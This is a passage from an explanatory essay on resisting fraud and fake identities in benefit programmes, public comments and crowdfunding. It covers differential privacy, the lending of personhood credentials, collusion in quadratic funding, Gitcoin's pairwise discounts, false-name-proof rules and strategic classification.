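- The match itself can be sensitive, for instance if one list contains patients of a drug clinic.
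- An agency can add names it is merely curious about and learn which of them are on the other list.
- If the agencies repeat the comparison every week, the changes reveal who has just joined or left.

Some organisations exchange ID numbers scrambled without the keys, which is much weaker. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can scramble all of them and look for matches. Private matching also doesn't correct bad data or override the legal limits on data sharing. HMRC would have stopped the same families' child benefit even if it had matched the faulty travel records privately.

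### Publishing fraud figures

Statistics can expose people too. If a town reports seven false claims one month and eight the next, and only one new family has applied, the neighbours can guess who cheated. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise. It ensures that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection.

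With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, and the noise changes a count by about 2 on average, up or down. A programme that found 237 false claims might publish 235 or 240, which is accurate enough for setting a budget. But each further statistic about the same people weakens the protection, and after ten such counts the factor could reach 148.

The same guarantee makes the method unsuitable for deciding individual cases, because the result can barely depend on any one person's record. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular claimant cheated could be right at most 62% of the time at ε = 0.5, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

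Counts for each helper fall in between. In the invented benefit programme, adding noise of about 2 to each count would hide any single claimant but not a broker with 50 false claims. Agencies could therefore share rough figures about helpers without exposing their clients, though staff would still need the real files before acting against anyone.

### Real people who act for someone else

A credential proves that its holder is distinct but doesn't show whether they are acting for themselves. The people Lloyd and Strong's marketers bribed could all have presented valid credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the guarantees of World and Privacy Pass hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

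The best evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged on at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Bots could not solve the puzzles at the time, and hardly anyone was quick enough to complete the test for more than two accounts. People earned $2 to $14 each time.

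Idena's test kept out bots, but organisers soon began paying people to take it and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, estimate that by May 2022 just 23 entities controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts. Nikulin is one of Idena's founders and Berman owned its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. Some of these pools of accounts were cooperative, and the researchers could not always tell them from exploitative ones. They say that organisers paid participants "at best", so it is unclear how many people got nothing or had little choice.

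Idena may be an extreme case because it paid people simply for being human. But benefits pay far more, about $2,000 per refund in one ghost-student case, so an organiser could offer much more than $14 for the use of a credential and still profit.

Requiring credentials would still make fake comments more expensive. If Broadband for America's campaign had needed a real person's credential for each of its 8.5 million fake comments and had paid $2 for each one, it would have spent $17 million instead of $4.2 million and had to recruit about one in forty Americans.

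### Can anything stop people lending their credentials?

One proposal is to lock the credential inside a phone's secure hardware. This stops a thief from copying it, so stolen personal data of the kind the ghost-student fraudsters bought would no longer be enough, but the owner can still cooperate with a fraudster. Rufini and Visconti (2026), in *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, showed that two people could combine their credentials and pass as one person in the European Commission's reference software, for instance by pairing one person's identity with the other's degree. Giving all of a person's credentials the same key would prevent this, but websites could then use the key to track that person. Rufini and Visconti propose an extra certificate that confirms the credentials are in the same phone without allowing tracking. This would stop people from combining credentials,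 but a recruited claimant could still approve a broker's form on his own phone.

Applicants could also renew their credentials regularly in person. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", where everyone attends at the same time so that nobody can enrol twice. Renewal cancels credentials whose owners have died or lost control of them, and it forces an organiser to stay on good terms with recruits. But Idena required renewal every few weeks, and organisers kept paying them. People would also have to travel to renew, which is hardest for those who are ill, disabled or caring for someone.

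The law could punish people who lend credentials, but in an anonymous system the authorities may not be able to find them. Porcelli's design is meant to let people delegate their tokens to software, and a website can't distinguish a delegated token from a rented one. A benefit file does name the claimant, but penalties would fall on people like the homeless recruits and give them another reason not to report the broker.

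A system could also automatically penalize owners who lend their keys. Idena locked away 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone who withdrew the money lost the account. A person who sold a key could therefore withdraw the money afterwards and leave the buyer with nothing. This seems to have discouraged outright sales, but it did not prevent renting, because both sides gained by keeping the account open. Another idea is to make one secret unlock everything the owner has, including their bank account and medical records, so that nobody would dare share it. That might deter people with savings, but it would be less of a deterrent to people with empty bank accounts, and anyone who coerced an owner into sharing the secret would gain access to everything it unlocks.

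A strict limit of one use per programme is a fairer deterrent, since a person who lends their credential for a benefit can't claim that benefit themselves. Organisers would then look for people who don't plan to claim, much as the ghost-student fraudsters did. Most people never comment on a regulation, so they would give up nothing by lending a credential for that purpose.

### People without papers or phones

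About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and many others have no suitable phone. A programme that required a credential would turn them away before assessing their need. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that checking aid applicants this way could keep some eligible people from getting help.

RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* explains that the European wallet is voluntary and that Estonia will still accept its ID card and Mobile-ID. A voluntary system can still disadvantage people if the alternative is a long queue at an office. Letting a social worker vouch for someone without papers would help, but a dishonest broker could exploit vouching too, so the programme would have to audit the people who vouch.

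Any rule that only the owner may use a credential also affects people who help applicants honestly. A daughter who applies for her father on his phone uses his credential just as a broker uses a recruit's. The father needs a way to name her as his representative, which means giving up some anonymity.

### What an issuer could do with its power

An issuer decides who counts as a person, so a hostile government could withhold or cancel dissidents' credentials. In Porcelli's design, someone whose identity the state cancels can't get new tokens, but the tokens they already hold work until the current signing key expires. With several issuers, people refused by one can apply to another, but each person can also obtain more identities.

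A corrupt issuer could also sign credentials for people who do not exist. A principal who bribed an issuer could submit many fake applicants who pass every check, and they would be very hard to find because the system protects users' anonymity. Issuers could publish how many people they have enrolled, and auditors could visit a random sample of those people. If a programme received more tags from an issuer than the issuer had enrolled people, the fraud would be obvious. But comparing those totals would not reveal a few thousand false credentials among millions, because most genuine holders never apply to any one programme.

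## Can the decision rule make bought support worth less?

Credentials raise the price of a fake supporter, but the decision rule determines how many supporters a principal needs and what they can win. Manipulation pays when

*V* > *n* × *c* + *q* × *P*

Here *V* is what the changed decision is worth to the principal, *n* is the number of intermediaries the principal needs, *c* is the cost of each, *q* is the chance of a penalty and *P* is its size.

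Suppose a city gives $50,000 to the community project with the most online votes, and the leading project has 2,000. A rival with no real support would have to buy 2,001 votes. At $5 each, with a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, that would cost $15,005 on average, so it pays. Any one of these changes would make it unprofitable:

| Term | Now | Change needed | How the city could try to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
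| *V* | $50,000 | $15,000 | Cap the award |
| *n* | 2,001 | 9,001 | Give linked votes less weight |
| *c* | $5 | $23 | Require a credential for each vote |
| *q* | 5% | 40% | Audit voters and pursue whoever paid them |

The city fully controls the award and the voting rule. It has less control over the price of a vote, which depends partly on the market for fake accounts. It can only impose penalties if it can prove who paid, and intermediaries make that difficult.

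### Why rewarding small voices invites fake ones

Any rule that counts supporters invites Sybil attacks, and rules that give small supporters extra weight invite them even more.

Many cryptocurrency projects let people vote with tokens they have bought, one vote per token, so the richest holders dominate. *Quadratic voting* is meant to prevent this by giving each account the square root of its tokens in votes, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But if opening an account and voting from it costs one token in fees, the same person can open 5,000 accounts, keep one token in each and cast 5,000 votes. If the fee is four tokens, they can still cast 2,500 votes by keeping four tokens in each of 1,250 accounts.

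*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that under any rule that depends only on account balances, an attacker with twice as many tokens can always get about twice as many votes, even if each account carries a fixed fee. A fee that rose with each extra account would prevent this, but the organisation would have to know which accounts had the same owner.

The researchers also calculated what it would have cost to match all the votes cast on 50 real proposals. For Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average was $302.6 million at one vote per token and about $75,000 under quadratic voting. These calculations assume that honest holders each keep their tokens in one account. If honest holders split their tokens too, the attacker's advantage would disappear, but the richest holders would dominate again.

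### How $100 becomes $10,000

*Quadratic funding* applies a similar idea to donations. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed it for things that benefit many people, such as free software. Donors tend to give too little to these because each considers only their own benefit. To make up for this, a sponsor tops up the gifts until the project's total equals the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots.

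| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| Four of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| One hundred of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

A principal who owns the project can therefore split $100 among 100 proxies, get the $100 back and collect $9,900 from the sponsor, which leaves up to $99 to pay each proxy. If each proxy contributes $1, the matching money grows roughly with the square of the number of proxies, while the cost of paying them grows only in proportion to their number. At $20 per proxy, the principal would lose $110 with ten proxies but make a profit of $7,900 with 100.

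Sponsors have limited budgets, so in practice they scale the matching money down. Even at a tenth of the full rate, the 100 proxies would bring in $990.

Buterin and colleagues point out that conspirators have a reason to cheat one another. In their example, 100 people each contribute $1,000 and share the proceeds, making a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets a share and ends up $801 better off than if they had contributed. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that collusion can last when funding rounds repeat. A broker can also prevent this cheating by paying members only after they prove they donated, just as sellers of fake reviews pay only on proof of the review.

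### Discounting people who give alike

One response is to reduce the matching money for donors who seem connected. The matching formula pays for each pair of donors. If 100 people each give $1 to a project, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair earns the project $2, for a total of $9,900. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* proposes multiplying each pair's amount by *M*/(*M* + *T*), where *T* measures how much the two donors give to the same projects and *M* is a number the sponsor chooses.

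If *M* is 10, the 100 proxies giving $1 each would still earn $9,000 in matching money. If they gave $100 each, the discount would cut their matching money from $990,000 to $90,000. The discount therefore works well against a few rich conspirators but poorly against many cheap accounts making small gifts.

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for free software and similar projects, adopted a stronger discount in late 2023. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that the method treats each project's donors as a group. It then compares every pair of groups, ignoring anyone who belongs to both, and pays matching money only where people in each group support the project.

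Under the published formula, if 100 proxies each gave $1 to a fake project and nothing to any other, the project would get no matching money, because the proxies would all be in one group. An organiser could get round this by spending another $100 to have each proxy also give $1 to a different genuine project. The formula would then produce $4,950 before scaling. Gitcoin has since revised the calculation, so the figures would now differ.

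### How the discount performed

Of the 38 funding rounds that Miller and colleagues counted after the discount became available, 32 used it, alone or blended with the ordinary formula. All eight volunteer round managers they interviewed thought it distributed money better. These findings are evidence that organisers liked the discount, but they don't measure fraud. The researchers were also assessing their own design, and one of them had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

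In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the discount on data from a round with about 4,000 donors. They split each project's ten biggest donors into many accounts without adding any money. Under the discount, 1,000 fake accounts raised a project's share of the funding by at most 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledged that other attacks might work better.

In a 2024 round, Gitcoin combined the discount with software that assessed whether each donor's cryptocurrency wallet belonged to a real person. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that the software excluded 42% of wallets from matching, and acknowledges that it sometimes misclassifies new users as fake. The error rate is unknown because nobody had a list of the real people.

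Giveth ran two rounds in October 2025 that combined the discount with identity checks and caps on each project's matching money (Giveth, 2025). Staff then looked for fake donors who had got through, and removing the ones they found made no practical difference to the results. The discount may have left those accounts with little or no influence, or staff may have found only the most obvious ones.

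*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* finds no clear winner after six years of experiments with such formulas. Gitcoin stopped relying on quadratic funding alone in 2025, when it also began rewarding projects for past work (Gitcoin, 2026).

### Rules that make extra names useless

Economists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by posing as several people. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because a second vote can change the result. A vote between two options is false-name-proof if an option wins only with unanimous support and a coin toss settles any disagreement. Extra supporters are then useless, whether invented or hired, though a principal could still bribe a lone dissenter. The drawback is that even a majority of 999 to 1 gets only a coin toss.

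When fake votes cost money, the decision rule can give a little weight to the number of votes without making fake ones worth buying. Each extra vote must raise a project's chance of winning by no more than *c*/*V*, the cost of a vote divided by the value of winning. In the city's contest, with votes at $5 and a $50,000 award, that limit is one in 10,000, so a thousand extra votes could improve a project's chances by at most ten percentage points.

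Complete protection would do even more harm to matching funds. Joel_m and umarkhaneth consider a rule under which nobody could gain by splitting a gift between accounts. A sponsor can't tell whether Alice and Bob are two people or two accounts belonging to Charlie, so together they must earn no more matching money than Charlie would by giving the same total from one account. The same argument applies to any two donors, so the whole crowd can earn no more than a single donor, who gets no matching money.

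Auctions have a similar problem. A standard efficient auction gives the items to whoever values them most and charges each winner for what the other bidders lose. Suppose one bidder values a pair of items at $100 and another values it at $80. The second bidder should lose, but can pose as two people who each bid $80 for one item. The two false names win and pay $20 each, so the bidder gets the pair for $40. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo report in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* that when bidders can bid on combinations of items, no auction can be both fully efficient and false-name-proof if it must also meet a further condition.

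Hiring can be even more expensive. To remove a contractor's incentive to pose as two, the buyer must pay at least as much under one name as the contractor would earn under both. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) proves that guarding against repeated splits can make a buyer overpay exponentially.

Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, suggests checking only some identities. If option A wins by 600 votes to 400, staff need only confirm that 401 of its supporters are different people. This takes much less work than checking all 1,000 voters, but it doesn't address votes bought from real people. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, consider combinations of such methods the most promising approach.

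### When applicants adapt to a published rule

Most benefit decisions depend on the applicant's details, not on how many supporters the applicant has. Applicants may be able to change those details. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues introduced a model of this called *strategic classification*. The decision-maker chooses and publishes a rule, anticipating that applicants will change their details if acceptance is worth the money or effort to them. In the original example, a university favours applicants from homes with many books, so parents fill the attic with unread books.

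Suppose an agency wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 60. Acceptance is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $100, so applicants will buy up to ten points. If the agency sets the cut-off at 70, everyone with a true score of at least 60 will reach it and nobody else will. The decisions are all correct, but an applicant with a true score of 60 has to spend $1,000 to be accepted.

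*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to let one applicant's manipulation harm others. For example, if every parent buys books, the price rises, and if too many students claim to be top of the class, the university may investigate them all. An applicant's payoff is the benefit from a higher score, minus the cost of their own manipulation, minus the harm from other people's manipulation. Under certain assumptions, including that any two applicants harm each other equally, the paper proves that there is exactly one stable outcome. A computer can find this outcome efficiently, which helps the decision-maker choose a rule.

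In both models, applicants make their own choices and pay their own costs, but a broker changes this. Suppose the equipment and practice needed for forgery cost $5,000, and each false application costs another $20. An applicant acting alone would pay $5,020 for a benefit worth $1,000, and so wouldn't bother. A broker with 50 clients would pay $120 per application. Each new client lowers the cost per application, whereas in the 2024 model other people's manipulation is a burden. The broker can also learn from one client's refusal how to write the next client's form, and may leave the client to face the penalty. An agency that set its cut-off by what manipulation costs a lone applicant would therefore set it too low to stop the broker.

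### Secrecy, chance, caps and human review

Hiding the decision rule to prevent manipulation can lead an agency to make more wrong decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Some alter their details even when it gains them nothing, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn from mistakes. In the worst cases, secrecy multiplies the number of wrong decisions, and the increase can be about tenfold if each past rule has 90% as much influence as the one after it.

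The mathematics doesn't include brokers, but a secret cut-off probably favours them over honest applicants, who may get only one try. If the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 100, a broker who can vary clients' scores can find it in seven applications by halving the remaining range each time.

Changing the cut-off at random would frustrate that search, but two identical applicants could then get different answers. Choosing at random whom to audit is fairer. Random sampling doesn't help with public comments, because if four fifths of them are fake, as in the net-neutrality case, about four fifths of the sample will be too.

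A cap limits what an organiser can win from one project, account or helper. In the larger of Giveth's two rounds, no project could receive more than $10,000 in matching money. Ten of the 55 projects reached that limit, so the cap also limited funding for some popular ones. An organiser can get around the cap by entering several projects, so the sponsor also has to vet projects. For benefits applications, exceeding a cap per helper should trigger a review instead of a refusal, or a busy adviser's last clients would be turned away.

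Human review makes the most sense for large decisions, where the extra work is small compared with the money at stake. The threshold should apply to the total going to one payee, since Lloyd and Strong made their money from thousands of modest commissions. Officials reading public comments can record each argument once, however many people send it. Copies then add nothing, but officials lose some information about how many people care, and language models can keep generating new arguments.

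### Who pays for a stricter rule

Stricter rules are hardest on honest people who find them costly to meet. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups of applicants who face different costs for raising their scores. In the agency example, suppose an extra point costs group A $100 and group B $200, perhaps because people in group B have irregular work and struggle to get documents. The agency still wants to accept applicants with true scores of 60 or more.

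| Cut-off | Lowest true score accepted, group A | Lowest true score accepted, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55 | 60 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 |

No single cut-off is right for both groups, because the agency accepts some unqualified people from group A at 65 and rejects some qualified people from group B at 70. Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of error also occurs in much more general versions of the model.

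Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose the agency uses a cut-off of 65, then pays half of group B's costs. Both groups can now buy ten points, so the agency can eliminate its errors by moving the cut-off to 70. A group B applicant with a true score of 62 used to spend $600 on the three points needed to pass and now spends $800 on eight. Nobody in group B is better off, and some people in both groups are worse off. This result is theoretical, and an agency could avoid it by leaving the cut-off alone or by making the documents easier for everyone to get.

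Some evidence from real rounds suggests that discounts on linked voices may also penalise genuine supporters. One manager told Miller and colleagues in an interview that people who independently reached the same conclusion about which projects were good got penalised for it. After the 2024 round, the developer group ICDevs complained that, by its own count, its matching rate ranked 271st out of 274. Gitcoin found that over 80% of the group's donors had passed the wallet check, and suggested that they might have supported too narrow a range of other projects. Many of the donors were newcomers whom ICDevs had brought to the platform.

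Buterin's defence is that close-knit groups need less subsidy because they can already organise themselves. This is reasonable when a sponsor is deciding how to spend spare money, but less convincing when a poor community has a shared problem and no other source of funds. It doesn't apply to benefits, because someone who qualifies is owed the same amount however many of their neighbours apply through the same adviser.
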